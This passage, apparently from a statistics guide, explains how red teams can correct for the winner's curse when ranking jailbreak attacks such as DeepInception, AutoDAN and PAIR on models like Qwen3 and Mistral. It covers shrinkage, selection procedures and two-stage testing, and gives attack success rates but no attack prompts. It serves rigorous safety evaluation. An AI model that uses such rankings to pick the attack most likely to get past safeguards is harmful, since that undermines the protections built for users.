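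The guarantee covers the total over all the methods, so the estimate for the leader alone can still get worse.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later explained the James–Stein estimate as a form of empirical Bayes. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate is before the test, and updates it with the score to get a posterior. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the whole group's scores. Berman, Zhang and Zhao note in *Valuing Winners* (2026) that this works best when there are enough methods to estimate τ² well and the true rates plausibly come from a common distribution.

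For success rates, the usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. A method with s successes on n requests then has the estimate

(s + a) / (n + a + b)

This is the same as adding a + b imaginary requests to the test, a of which succeeded. B is n / (n + a + b), so the imaginary requests matter less as the real test grows. Unlike the standard error formula, this version works when a method scores zero.

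Shrinkage can change the order of methods only when they face different numbers of requests. Suppose that true rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An attack that scores 60% on 20 requests then has an estimated true rate of 49%, while one that scores 57% on 500 requests has an estimate of 56%, so the second attack is the better choice despite its lower score.

### A small correction for eight attacks

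The reliability of 0.93 for the eight attacks on Qwen3 comes from the formula for estimating B. Their scores averaged 23.25%, with a variance of 399 squared points, and the average squared standard error was about 29, so B is 1 − 29/399. The estimate for the leader, DeepInception, is

23.25 + 0.93 × (50 − 23.25) ≈ 48%

The beta version gives the same answer. It adds about four imaginary requests to each attack's test and counts just under one of them as a success. AutoDAN's estimated success rate falls from 46% to 44%, and the rate for low-resource languages rises from zero to 1.7%.

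The correction is small because the attacks differ by far more than their standard errors. Eight scores are enough to show this, but not to determine B exactly. If the true rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for B runs from about 0.84 to 0.98, which puts DeepInception's corrected rate between 46% and 50%.

Shrinkage does not help determine which of the top two attacks is better. The probability that DeepInception beats AutoDAN is 65% with the beta prior fitted to the eight scores, the same as with a prior under which every true rate is equally likely. B describes the whole field, and most of the spread comes from the gap between the strong attacks and the three that scored 4% or less, so a high B is not evidence that the leader is ahead of its closest rival.

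### A doubtful correction for three templates

PAIR's templates on Mistral-7B are a harder case because there are only three and their scores are closer together. Each score comes from 100 requests.

| Rounds of refinement | Scores | Variance of the scores | Average squared standard error | B | Leader's score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 13 | 16 | 0 | 24% | 20% |
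| 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 67 | 24 | 0.65 | 47% | 45% |
| 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 76 | 24 | 0.69 | 69% | 66% |

After one round, chance could easily explain the differences, so all three templates get the same estimate. After three rounds, the leader's estimate keeps about 7 points of its 10-point lead over the average.

But three scores are too few to estimate B precisely. The calculation that gave a range of 0.84 to 0.98 for the eight attacks gives 0 to 0.99 for the three-round scores, so the estimate for the leading template could be anywhere from 59% to 69%. The James–Stein formula makes no correction for three methods, because K − 3 is zero. A tester with only a few methods would do better to take τ² from earlier tests of similar methods, if any exist.

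These calculations also treat the errors as independent. If the methods share part of their error because they face the same requests, the tester should subtract only the part that differs between them. If half the error variance were shared, B after three rounds would rise from 0.69 to 0.84, and the leader's estimate would be 67%. For these templates, 0.69 is probably closer, because their successes overlapped only slightly more than independent successes would.

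The choice of group can matter more than the exact value of B. Bijection learning's best score on Mistral was 81%. Pulling it toward 15.9%, the average of all 36 settings, would treat two different kinds of attack as one. A sensible correction would pull it toward about 65%, the average of the six settings that, like the winner, left every letter unchanged.

### Outliers in Meta's product tests

Ordinary shrinkage moves every score toward the average, and it moves the most distant scores the most. This is a problem if a few methods really are exceptional, because their estimates are lowered the most. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy developed at Meta, which tests product changes on randomly chosen users and launches those that score well.

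Their method gives each test its own prior variance. In place of τ², it uses

((score − m)² + τ²) / 4

It takes τ² from a collection of past experiments and normally sets m to zero, since most product changes have little effect. Scores within about 1.7 prior standard deviations of m shrink more than under the ordinary formula, and scores beyond that shrink less. The correction approaches zero for extreme scores and never exceeds one standard error. The weakness is that each score affects its own correction, so a result that is extreme only by luck also keeps most of its lead.

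In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when the prior was right, and removed selection bias entirely. When the true effects included more outliers than a bell curve would have, it could do worse than no correction. Meta's method beat the raw scores in both cases. Some simulated launches depended on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. Meta's method still reduced the bias there, but its intervals were wider than necessary. A tester who picks an attack for both its success rate and its low cost, then corrects only the success rate, is in a similar position.

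Mudd and colleagues also took 167 real tests that Meta had later repeated on new users and compared each estimate with the result of the repeat. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw scores, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with Meta's method, which is 21% lower than for the raw scores. The repeats have sampling errors of their own, which no correction can remove, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger.

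This is good evidence for shrinkage as a way to forecast a second measurement, but weaker evidence about winners, because the 167 tests were those with repeats, whether or not they had led to a launch. In a shorter version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) reported that 92% of the uncorrected 90% intervals covered the result, compared with 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. Strong selection would normally have pushed the uncorrected figure below 90%.

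### A job training program that beat twelve others

Economists have developed corrections that don't need a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) illustrates a correction of this kind with JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts in the 1980s. At 12 of the 13 sites, the effects on earnings were small and not statistically significant. At the other, the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, participants earned $6,547 more than the control group over the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the program at 12 new sites. Participants there earned $1,135 less than the control group, with a standard error of $1,315.

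The winner's curse was an obvious possible explanation. Andrews and colleagues simulated trials with the same standard errors as JOBSTART and with true differences between sites about as large as the data suggested. The winning site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time, typically by nearly $2,000. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

Their first correction, conditional inference, accounts for the site having been selected because its estimate was the highest. CET would not have won with an estimate below the runner-up's $2,093, so its possible winning estimates follow a bell curve with everything below $2,093 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true effect at which a winning estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below CET's actual estimate of $6,547. The correction is tiny when the winner is far ahead of the runner-up,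 because the cut removes almost nothing, but it can be very large when the two are close.

The second method, projection, starts with intervals wide enough to contain the true values of all the options at once 95% of the time, so the winner's interval is valid whichever option wins. A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, but a projection interval extends 2.24 with two options, 2.8 with ten and 3.28 with fifty. The interval stays this wide even if the winner is obvious, and the method doesn't lower the winner's estimate.

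The third method, hybrid inference, combines the other two. It builds a 99.5% projection interval, then does the conditional calculation assuming the true value lies inside it. A slightly stricter error allowance makes up for the 0.5% chance that the assumption is wrong. The result is never wider than the 99.5% projection interval. Andrews and colleagues recommend it unless someone needs a guarantee for one particular winner. A company that publishes a comparison only when its own attack comes first would need the conditional version, because readers never see the other outcomes.

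The table compares these methods for CET, which led by a wide margin, and for DeepInception on Qwen3, which led by only 4 points. Andrews and colleagues calculated the first four results for CET. The others follow from the published scores, assuming independent, roughly bell-shaped errors.

| Method | CET's effect on earnings (95% interval) | DeepInception's ASR on Qwen3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
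| No correction | $6,547 ($3,615 to $9,479) | 50% (36% to 64%) |
| Conditional | $6,544 ($3,485 to $9,478) | 44% (3% to 63%) |
| Projection | $6,547 ($2,232 to $10,862) | 50% (31% to 69%) |
| Hybrid | $6,545 ($3,420 to $9,538) | 44% (26% to 63%) |
| Ordinary shrinkage | $2,950 ($1,150 to $4,750) | 48% (35% to 61%) |

CET's conditional estimate is only $3 lower than the raw one, because the site won by about three standard errors. For DeepInception, the conditional interval extends down to 3%. A very weak attack would rarely score above AutoDAN's 46%, but if it did, it would probably score just above it, as DeepInception did. Conditional on the win, a narrow margin is therefore little evidence of how weak the winner might be. The 3% is rough, since errors near zero don't follow a bell curve, but the problem is general, and other researchers have proved that these intervals have infinite length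 on average.

Shrinkage reverses the pattern, barely changing DeepInception's estimate but cutting CET's by more than half. The other 12 sites were so similar that a true effect of $6,547 would be about five standard deviations above the average site, which is almost impossible if true effects follow a bell curve. Meta's version of shrinkage, which allows for outliers, would put CET at about $5,400. The choice between these estimates depends on whether one believes a site could be that exceptional. CET also did well in a separate trial with single mothers, which gives it some support.

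Luck alone does not explain the failure at the new sites under any version of the correction. Using the conditional method, Andrews and colleagues predicted that a repeat with the same true effect would give a result between $2,609 and $10,449. Even the shrunken estimate of $2,950 is about 2.5 standard errors above the actual result. They had to infer the original standard errors from the published significance levels. The conclusion would change only if those standard errors were at least 1.72 times larger, which would contradict the published levels.

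The remaining explanations are differences between the sites, such as CET's close ties with local employers. Poor copying can't be the whole explanation, because the four new sites that followed the program most closely averaged −$1,556. A red-teamer whose clear winner fails on a new target model should likewise suspect the change of target before luck.

Corrections can also undermine a result. The 2019 working-paper version of *Inference on Winners* analyses an experiment on charitable giving that tried several ways of matching donations. The corrected estimates for the one that performed best were below the lower end of its ordinary confidence interval.

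### Good estimates with bad intervals

Andrews and colleagues also studied a choice among neighbourhoods. Researchers in Seattle had used noisy estimates to pick areas where children from poor families tend to earn more as adults, then helped families with housing vouchers move there. Andrews and colleagues repeated the selection for the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States, choosing the top third of neighbourhoods in each.

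On the raw estimates, children in the chosen areas were 12.25 percentiles higher in the income distribution than those in the areas where voucher families typically lived. The hybrid method lowered this estimate to 10.27 percentiles and the conditional method to 8.19. The hybrid intervals were between 3 and 4 percentiles wide on average and excluded zero in all 50 zones. The conditional intervals averaged about 20 percentiles wide and included zero in 22 zones. They are so wide because their guarantee must hold for each possible choice of a third of the neighbourhoods, and there are an enormous number of such choices.

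In simulations based on these data, empirical Bayes shrinkage with a bell-curve prior usually had the smallest typical error of the four estimates compared. But its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time in one zone and just over 80% of the time in the best zone. They contained it least often where the true differences between neighbourhoods looked least like a bell curve.

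A tester can therefore use shrinkage for a single best guess while being wary of its interval. Attack scores often don't follow a bell curve either. On Qwen3, for example, three of the eight scores are near zero and the other five are spread between 20% and 50%.

### Correcting less when the winner is clear

Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction produces an interval whose width depends on how many options are close to the leader. Projection divides the allowed error probability among all the options, including those far behind. The zoom correction gives those options very wide intervals, which use almost none of the allowed error, and leaves the rest for the contenders. As the winner's lead grows, its interval narrows to the ordinary uncorrected one. Hybrid intervals never get quite that narrow, because the hybrid method always reserves part of the allowed error for its first step.

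The resulting interval usually extends further below the winner's score than above it, since the score is more likely to be too high. The interval is valid however the errors are related, which suits attacks tested on the same requests. The hybrid method requires the strength of the correlation between errors, which published totals don't show.

Zrnic and Fithian also use the method to list every option that could plausibly be the best. For Chatbot Arena win rates, the list had six language models, compared with nine under a standard correction. For the site's main scores, it had one model instead of two.

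On small tests the gain can disappear. With eight attacks and unknown correlations, the interval narrows at its lower end only if some attack trails the leader by more than about 11 standard errors. On Qwen3, the weakest attack trails DeepInception by only about seven standard errors. With 500 requests per attack and the same scores, the four weakest attacks would drop out of the correction.

### Whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection

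Mudd and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about whether Bayesian estimates need any correction for the winner's curse. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that they don't, because a posterior is already based on all the data, and the data determine which option won. Learning which option won therefore adds no information, so the estimate for an option is the same whether the tester picked it for its high score or at random.

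Suppose that true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. Attacks that score 60% then have an average true rate of 55%, whether they came first or third in their rankings. Rank depends on how other attacks scored, and once the distribution of true rates is known, those scores add no information about an attack's own true rate. Subtracting more from the shrunken estimate of 55% for first-place attacks would therefore make their estimates too low.

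The argument relies on the prior being right. A Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats every true value as equally plausible, gets the conventional confidence intervals. Andrews and colleagues point out that these intervals fail for winners. A flat prior would be correct if attacks' true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The best of ten would then have a true rate of about 91% on average, usually well ahead of the next, and luck would rarely decide the winner. But if all ten attacks have a true rate of 50%, a Bayesian with a flat prior will estimate about 58% for the winner, the same as with no correction.

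Even a good prior guarantees correct results only on average, across the situations it describes. The economists want intervals that work whatever the true values are, so theirs are wider. This is partly a disagreement about goals. A company that tests hundreds of attacks a year may care mainly about its average accuracy, while someone deciding whether to trust one defense in one product may want the stronger guarantee.

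Mudd and colleagues give two examples to show that the answer also depends on what the tester selected. If a company tests many different product changes and estimates the effects of those it launches, a Bayesian with a good prior needs no further correction. But if it tests one change several times and uses only the tests that passed its launch rule, the analysis has to allow for the missing results, because the true effect is the same in every test and only the luck differs.

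Both cases occur in red teaming. A benchmark that publishes all its scores resembles the first, and shrinkage can handle it. A researcher who runs one attack five times and reports the best run creates the second. Unpublished failures cause another problem for empirical Bayes. A prior estimated only from published attacks will have too high an average, so shrinkage would pull a new attack's score toward an inflated figure.

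### When correction helps and when it adds error

Whether to correct at all depends on what the number is for. Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Suppose that the winning attack scores 60%, its true rate is 52%, and another attack has the highest true rate, 55%. The winner's score is 8 points above its own true rate and 5 points above the best true rate. Choosing it instead of the best attack costs 3 points, which decision theorists call regret. These quantities always fit together in the same way:

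(winning score − winner's true rate) − (winning score − best true rate) = regret

A correction that helps when the options are close can make the estimate worse when one is clearly better. Berman and colleagues compared nine methods in simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 subjects in total. When the options were equal or close, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's true value. It chooses a winner on one half of the data, measures that option on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When one option was clearly better, leaving the winner's score uncorrected worked best.

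They measured the gap between the options in standard deviations of individual results and found that correction was unnecessary at a gap of 0.8, which is about 37 percentage points for success rates near 50%. With 50 subjects per option, the largest size in these simulations, that gap is four standard errors. On a test with 500 requests per attack, a gap of about 13 points would also be four standard errors, so the gap in points that makes correction unnecessary depends on the size of the test.

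Correction can add error because it has to estimate the bias from the same noisy data. Some methods that repeatedly resample the data overcorrected, so their estimates for the winner were too low. Their results also depended on settings that theory gives little help in choosing. Shrinkage did well on average squared error when the options were close. In another simulation, based on tests from a commercial platform where 82% of changes had no effect, shrinkage had the lowest squared error with few options, but resampling had lower error as the number of options grew toward ten.

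Success rates pose a particular problem because each result is a yes or a no. In simulations with such data, the order of the methods for bias and squared error hardly changed, but on small samples the hybrid intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Intervals that Berman and colleagues developed from a technique called empirical likelihood contained it close to 95% of the time. They were testing their own method, though they compared it with the others under many conditions. Their results are a reason to treat the hybrid interval for DeepInception as approximate, because it is based on only 50 requests.

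A correction that removes bias can still lead to a worse decision. Berman and colleagues consider a company that has a well-tested default and will switch only if a new option is convincingly better. Removing the bias usually makes the estimate more variable, so its interval widens and the company may reject a real improvement. A red team deciding whether to replace its standard attack has the same problem.

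For simply choosing a method, the raw scores did best at every size of gap, since a correction can't recover information that the test didn't collect. Berman and colleagues give the average regret for two options. If the true gap is g and the standard error of the measured gap is s, it is

g × (the chance that the worse option scores higher) = g × Φ(−g/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. The measured gap between DeepInception and AutoDAN had a standard error of 10 points. If the true gap is 4 points, a tester who picks the higher score will choose the worse attack about a third of the time, and the average loss over all choices is 1.4 points of ASR. A larger true gap makes a mistake worse but less likely, so the average loss peaks at 1.7 points, when the true gap is about 7.5 points.

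## Choosing methods and confirming the choice

No correction can show which of two closely matched attacks is stronger, so a tester who wants to choose better needs more data or a better way of collecting it. Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace it to farm and clinical trials in the 1950s. Researchers could already test whether grains differed in yield, but they also wanted to know which grain was best.

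Selection procedures are usually judged by their probability of correct selection, the chance that they pick the method that is truly best. Some procedures fix this probability and find the smallest test that achieves it, while others fix the size of the test and are designed to maximize the probability. A red team choosing the strongest of ten attacks for testing its next model could start by setting either the probability or the test size.

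### The smallest gap worth detecting

No test of a fixed size can be relied on to find the best attack if the top two might be almost equal. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer published a solution in which the tester chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, d. If the best attack leads every other by at least d, the procedure must pick it with a required probability, such as 95%. Bechhofer called the range of smaller gaps the indifference zone, where the tester doesn't mind which of the close attacks is picked.

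The hardest case outside that zone is the one in which all the rivals are exactly d behind, because each of them could overtake the best attack by luck. Write s for the standard deviation of a single result and n for the number of requests per attack, so that each score has a standard error of s/√n. The best attack's lead, measured in standard errors, is then

h = d × √n / s

Suppose the best attack's own error is z standard errors. A rival stays behind if its error is less than z + h, which has probability Φ(z + h). With k attacks, all the rivals stay behind with probability Φ(z + h)^(k − 1). Averaging this over the possible values of z gives the probability of correct selection. The tester finds the h that makes the average 95% and solves for n:

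n = (h × s / d)^2

For success rates, s is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. The table uses s = 0.5 and a required probability of 95%.

| Attacks compared | h | Requests per attack for a 10-point gap | Requests per attack for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 136 | 542 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 184 | 735 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 234 | 934 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 293 | 1,169 |

With ten attacks, a 5-point gap takes about 1,170 requests per attack, or almost 11,700 tests if each attack on each request counts as one test. Requiring a 90% probability instead would lower the number to about 890 requests per attack, and 99% would raise it to about 1,800.

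These figures assume success rates near 50% and independent errors. If all the true rates were near 10%, s would be 0.3 and a 5-point gap would require only about 420 requests. If half the error variance were shared by all the attacks because they faced the same requests, the number of requests needed would fall by half.

They also assume the worst case, which is rare. If the nine rivals trailed the best attack by 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45 points, about 550 requests per attack would be enough, because only the closest rival would have much chance of beating it by luck. In *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015) describe this difference between worst and typical cases as the main reason such procedures take more samples than they need. Any procedure with Bechhofer's guarantee has to allow for the worst case, since the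 tester doesn't know in advance which case applies.

Often several attacks will be within d of the best. Hong and colleagues therefore discuss a second guarantee, on the probability of good selection, which is the chance of picking any attack within d of the best. Bechhofer's procedure satisfies both guarantees. Some later procedures satisfy only the first, so they may choose poorly when several attacks are close to the best.

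### Keeping every plausible winner

Shanti Gupta's approach, from 1956, is to keep a list that contains the best attack with a required probability. The tester keeps every attack whose score is within a fixed margin of the top score. The best attack drops off the list only if some rival outscores it by more than the margin, which is most likely when all the attacks are equally good. The calculation is the same as Bechhofer's, so the margin uses the same h:

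margin = h × s / √n

With ten attacks and 100 requests each, the margin is 17 points. If the leader scores 60%, an attack that scores 45% stays on the list and one that scores 40% does not. The margin is also the smallest gap that a test of this size can detect with Bechhofer's guarantee, so 100 requests per attack are too few to reliably separate attacks that are closer than that.

For the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Qwen3 with 50 requests each, h is 3.31 and the margin is 23 points. The leader scored 50%, so the list contains the attacks that scored at least 27%: DeepInception, AutoDAN, PAP and GCG. The confidence intervals for ranks gave the same four contenders for first place.

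The length of the list depends on the data. If ten attacks are equally good, each has a 95% chance of staying on the list, so the list contains 9.5 of them on average. A tester who must cut the list to three regardless of the scores has to accept a higher risk of dropping the best attack.

### Stopping early and testing the contenders more

Fixed tests waste effort on attacks that are clearly losing. Sequential procedures look at the scores as they come in, drop attacks that fall too far behind and stop when one is far enough ahead. Peter Frazier's procedure, which Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier study, gives each attack a weight that grows with its successes. If all the attacks have had the same number of requests, the weight is

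e^(d × successes / s²)

An attack's weight divided by the total weight works like the probability that the attack is the best. With d at 5 points and s at 0.5, each extra success multiplies an attack's weight by 1.22. With only two attacks and a required probability of 95%, the test stops when one is 15 successes ahead. When the true gap is 5 points, this takes about 270 requests per attack on average, half as many as Bechhofer's fixed test.

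Frazier's original proof assumed the data follow a bell curve, which yes-or-no results don't follow. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier proved that the guarantee also holds for other kinds of data in the limit as d becomes small, if the variances are known. A red team could therefore use the procedure on success rates, but the guarantee is only approximate for a gap as large as 5 or 10 points.

A team with a fixed budget can instead decide how to divide it. The best-known rule is optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which gives more tests to attacks that are noisy or close to the leader. Write nᵢ for the number of requests for attack i, sᵢ for the standard deviation of its results and gᵢ for its distance behind the leader. For any two attacks i and j other than the leader,

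nᵢ / nⱼ = (sᵢ / gᵢ)² / (sⱼ / gⱼ)²

An attack 5 points behind therefore gets four times as many requests as one 10 points behind. The leader's share depends on all the others:

n for the leader = s for the leader × √(sum of (nᵢ / sᵢ)² over the other attacks)

Suppose the ten attacks have true rates of 60%, 55%, 50% and so on down to 15%, the team can send 3,000 requests, and s is about 0.5 for every attack. The rule gives the best attack about 1,210 requests, the second 1,160, the third 290 and the fourth 130, and the other six share the remaining 210. The team would then pick the best attack about 99% of the time, compared with 89% if every attack got 300 requests.

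That is too optimistic, because the rule uses the true rates, which the test is supposed to find. In practice the tester gives every attack a small first batch, puts the measured scores into the formula, runs another batch and repeats. An unlucky first batch can then skew how the remaining requests are divided. An attack with a true rate of 60% will succeed on 8 or fewer of its first 20 requests about 6% of the time, and might get few further requests to correct that low score. An attack with no successes in its first batch has a measured s of zero, so the formula would give it no more requests. Adding a few imaginary requests, as in the beta version of shrinkage, avoids this.

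Hong and colleagues note that fixed-budget procedures of this kind don't guarantee any particular probability of success. At best, they guarantee that a tester would find the best option with an unlimited budget. There is still a good theoretical reason to use OCBA, because it divides the budget in the way that Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja found makes the chance of a wrong choice shrink fastest as the budget grows.

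Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem under the name best-arm identification. It is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Usually every pull counts toward the gambler's winnings, but in best-arm identification only the final choice counts, as it does for a red team looking for its strongest attack. Work on best-arm identification usually assumes that results are bounded or have limited extremes, while classical ranking and selection assumes a bell curve with unknown variance. Success rates fit the bounded assumption because each result is 0 or 1.

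None of these adaptive methods gives a trustworthy score for the winner. Two equally good attacks would still finish Frazier's procedure 15 successes apart, because the procedure stops when one leads by that much. A tester who uses an adaptive method to choose an attack needs fresh data to score that attack.

### A two-stage procedure

The simplest way to get both a good choice and a trustworthy score is to test every attack briefly, then test the leading ones again on new requests. Statisticians worked on similar designs long before red teaming of language models began. In *A Two-Stage Minimax Procedure with Screening for Selecting the Largest Normal Mean*, Tamhane and Bechhofer calculated tables for a procedure that screens the options first, and compared it with the single-stage version. For red teaming, the steps would be as follows.

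1. Before any testing, write down the target model and its version, the kinds of request, the number of tries per request, the definition of success and the smallest gap that matters.
2. Read every request to check that complying with it would really be a failure. Divide the requests at random and lock away the ones for the confirmation test.
3. Choose each attack's settings on a separate set of requests, and keep a record of every setting tried.
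4. Screen all the attacks on the same requests with the same number of tries. Include the unaltered requests, also with that number of tries, as a baseline.
5. Make a shortlist by a rule fixed in advance, such as Gupta's margin or the top three. Add any attack that a second judge puts near the top, since the first judge may have underrated it.
6. Re-test the shortlist on the locked-away requests. Repeat each attack's search from the beginning instead of reusing the prompts it found, and have people label a sample of responses to each attack so that the judge's errors can be corrected.
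7. Publish the screening and confirmation scores side by side for every shortlisted attack, with their margins of error, the judge's error rates and the number of attacks and settings tried.

The number of candidates includes every setting tried, so ten attacks with nine settings each make ninety candidates. If all ninety were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average. Readers need the number of candidates because they can't tell from the winner's screening score alone whether it came from one candidate or ninety. Selection doesn't inflate the confirmation score, however many candidates there were.

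Re-testing only a shortlist saves human effort as well as tests. Labelling 200 responses per attack takes 2,000 labels for ten attacks but 600 for three. Including one or two randomly chosen low-scoring attacks in the re-test also helps the team tell whether a fall in the leaders' scores is due to chance or to harder requests.

### Published guidance and its limits

Official guidance supports several of these steps for ordinary benchmarks but not yet for red teaming. The most detailed is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the methods and objectives before collecting data. It also advises testers to record discarded settings,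 run several trials per item, choose the number of items with a power calculation where possible, and check automated judges against human judgments. It does not cover safeguard testing or red teaming.

The network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the items three ways, with a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. Those proportions are a poor fit for ranking attacks. With 300 requests, they would leave 60 to 90 for the confirmation test, and each score would have a standard error of 5 to 6.5 percentage points at a true success rate of 50%. The network offers the percentages as a rule of thumb and considers the absolute size of the sets more important. A team that has to distinguish between attacks with similar success rates should put most of its requests in the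 confirmation test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers tests that try to bring out the most a model can do. Researchers following it should run a pilot study, set a suitable baseline, avoid data leakage and report both negative and positive results. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST called them preliminary and expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

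The advice specific to red teaming comes mainly from Chouldechova and colleagues. They recommend defining what a test measures, comparing only rates that mean the same thing, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target or attack. A definition of success has to be sensible as well as precise. They give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, which is precise but useless.

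The rest of the procedure is an extension from theory. Gupta and Bechhofer developed their methods for crops and medicines, and no published standard for red teaming includes using those methods to shortlist attacks, repeating each attack's search in a second test, or reinstating attacks that a second judge favors. These steps follow from the evidence that luck, searches and judges can each put the wrong attack first, but nobody has yet compared the whole procedure with simpler ones on real attacks.

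### Dividing 3,000 tests between the two stages

The red team in the earlier example has ten attacks, whose true rates run from 60% down to 15% in steps of 5 points, and a budget of 3,000 tests. It screens all ten, retests the top three and chooses the one with the highest confirmation score. The table shows how splitting the budget between screening and confirmation affects the result, assuming independent errors and an s of 0.5.

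| Screening requests for each of ten attacks | Confirmation requests for each of three | Different requests needed | Chance that the best attack misses the shortlist | Chance of picking the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 833 | 883 | 3.7% | 95% |
| 100 | 667 | 767 | 0.7% | 96% |
| 200 | 333 | 533 | Under 0.1% | 90% |
| 300 | None | 300 | No shortlist | 89% |

Using a third of the budget for screening works best here. With 100 requests, the screening scores have a standard error of 5 points, which is precise enough to eliminate the weak attacks. The confirmation test then has a standard error of just under 2 points and can usually distinguish 60% from 55%. Screening with 200 requests is more cautious than necessary and leaves too little of the budget for the confirmation test.

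The second stage also gives a better estimate of the winner's rate. The top screening score on 100 requests would be nearly 3 points too high on average. Choosing among the three confirmation scores reintroduces a small winner's curse, which averages 0.2 points in this example and would average 1.6 points even if the three attacks were equally good. A team can remove this bias completely by choosing the winner after the screening and using the second stage only to measure the winner's rate, but it will then choose the wrong attack more often.

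Adding the screening and confirmation results is a more accurate way to choose the best attack than using the confirmation results alone. With 200 screening requests, it would raise the chance of picking the best attack from 90% to about 95%. The combined score still includes the luck that put the attack on the shortlist, so the team should publish the confirmation score as its estimate.

The advantage of two stages depends on having some clearly weak attacks to eliminate. In Bechhofer's worst case, with one attack at a 60% success rate and nine at 55%, a screening of 100 requests leaves the best attack off the shortlist about 35% of the time. Overall, the two-stage plan picks the best attack 61% of the time and the single-stage plan 59%. But any wrong choice in that case is only 5 points weaker than the best attack, so the team loses little by using two stages.

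### More requests or more runs

The two-stage plan needs 767 different requests, compared with 300 for a single stage with the same number of tests. Good requests are scarce, as JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful ones and AdvBench has 520, many of them near-duplicates. Chouldechova and colleagues show that reading through a collection can quickly rule out many of its requests. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, some categories had success rates of 80% to 94% with no attack. One of these was adult content, where the supposedly harmful requests included a question about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites.

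A team can partly make up for a shortage of requests by running each one several times. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by NIST, separate the variance between questions from the variance within them. If V_b is the variance between requests, V_w the average variance within a request and R the number of runs per request, a score on n requests has

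SE² = (V_b + V_w / R) / n

In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. V_b is then 1/12 and V_w is 1/6, so 300 requests with four runs each are as precise as 600 requests with one run each.

The best number of runs depends on costs. If writing and checking a new request costs c_q and one run costs c_r, the most precise test for a given amount of money has

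R = √((V_w / V_b) × (c_q / c_r))

If a new request uses as much of the budget as eight runs, R is 4 in this example. If new requests use almost none of it, running each request once is best. If the test uses best-of-K scoring, a run means a complete set of K tries.

The two variances can differ between tests with the same average score. According to NIST's summary of the report, language models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the table questions produced results that varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacy set, while extra questions would help more on the table set. A red team can estimate both variances for its own requests by running each one several times in a small pilot.

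A team with only 400 good requests could use 100 for screening and 300 for confirmation, with two runs per request in the second stage. This plan takes 2,800 tests. Under the same assumptions, it picks the best attack about 93% of the time, about 3 percentage points less than the 767-request plan.

Keller and colleagues also distinguish accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. The formula above is for the second, general accuracy. For the first, the requests are fixed, so only V_w / R matters. Their own method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. In their tests on 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for general accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

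Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives another reason for repeated runs, since two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so that a developer can find and fix the cause, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. For red teams, records of repeated runs would show whether an attack has found a stable weakness or succeeds occasionally on almost everything.

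### Keeping the confirmation requests secret

Requests lose their value as a confirmation test once attack developers have seen them. NIST (2026) started a program in July 2026 that could be a template for keeping them hidden. In this program, the AI Technology Evaluation, outside organisations supply data that nobody else can see, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that shows the uncertainty of each score. The program began with three tests and results from one model.

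The first tasks, listed in NIST's *FAQs*, concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, so the program doesn't yet cover red teaming. NIST warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, since the program still covers so few. A similar service for attacks would let many teams share one set of carefully checked requests. It would have to limit how often each team could submit, so that nobody could test 27 versions and publish only the best.

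### When the target model changes
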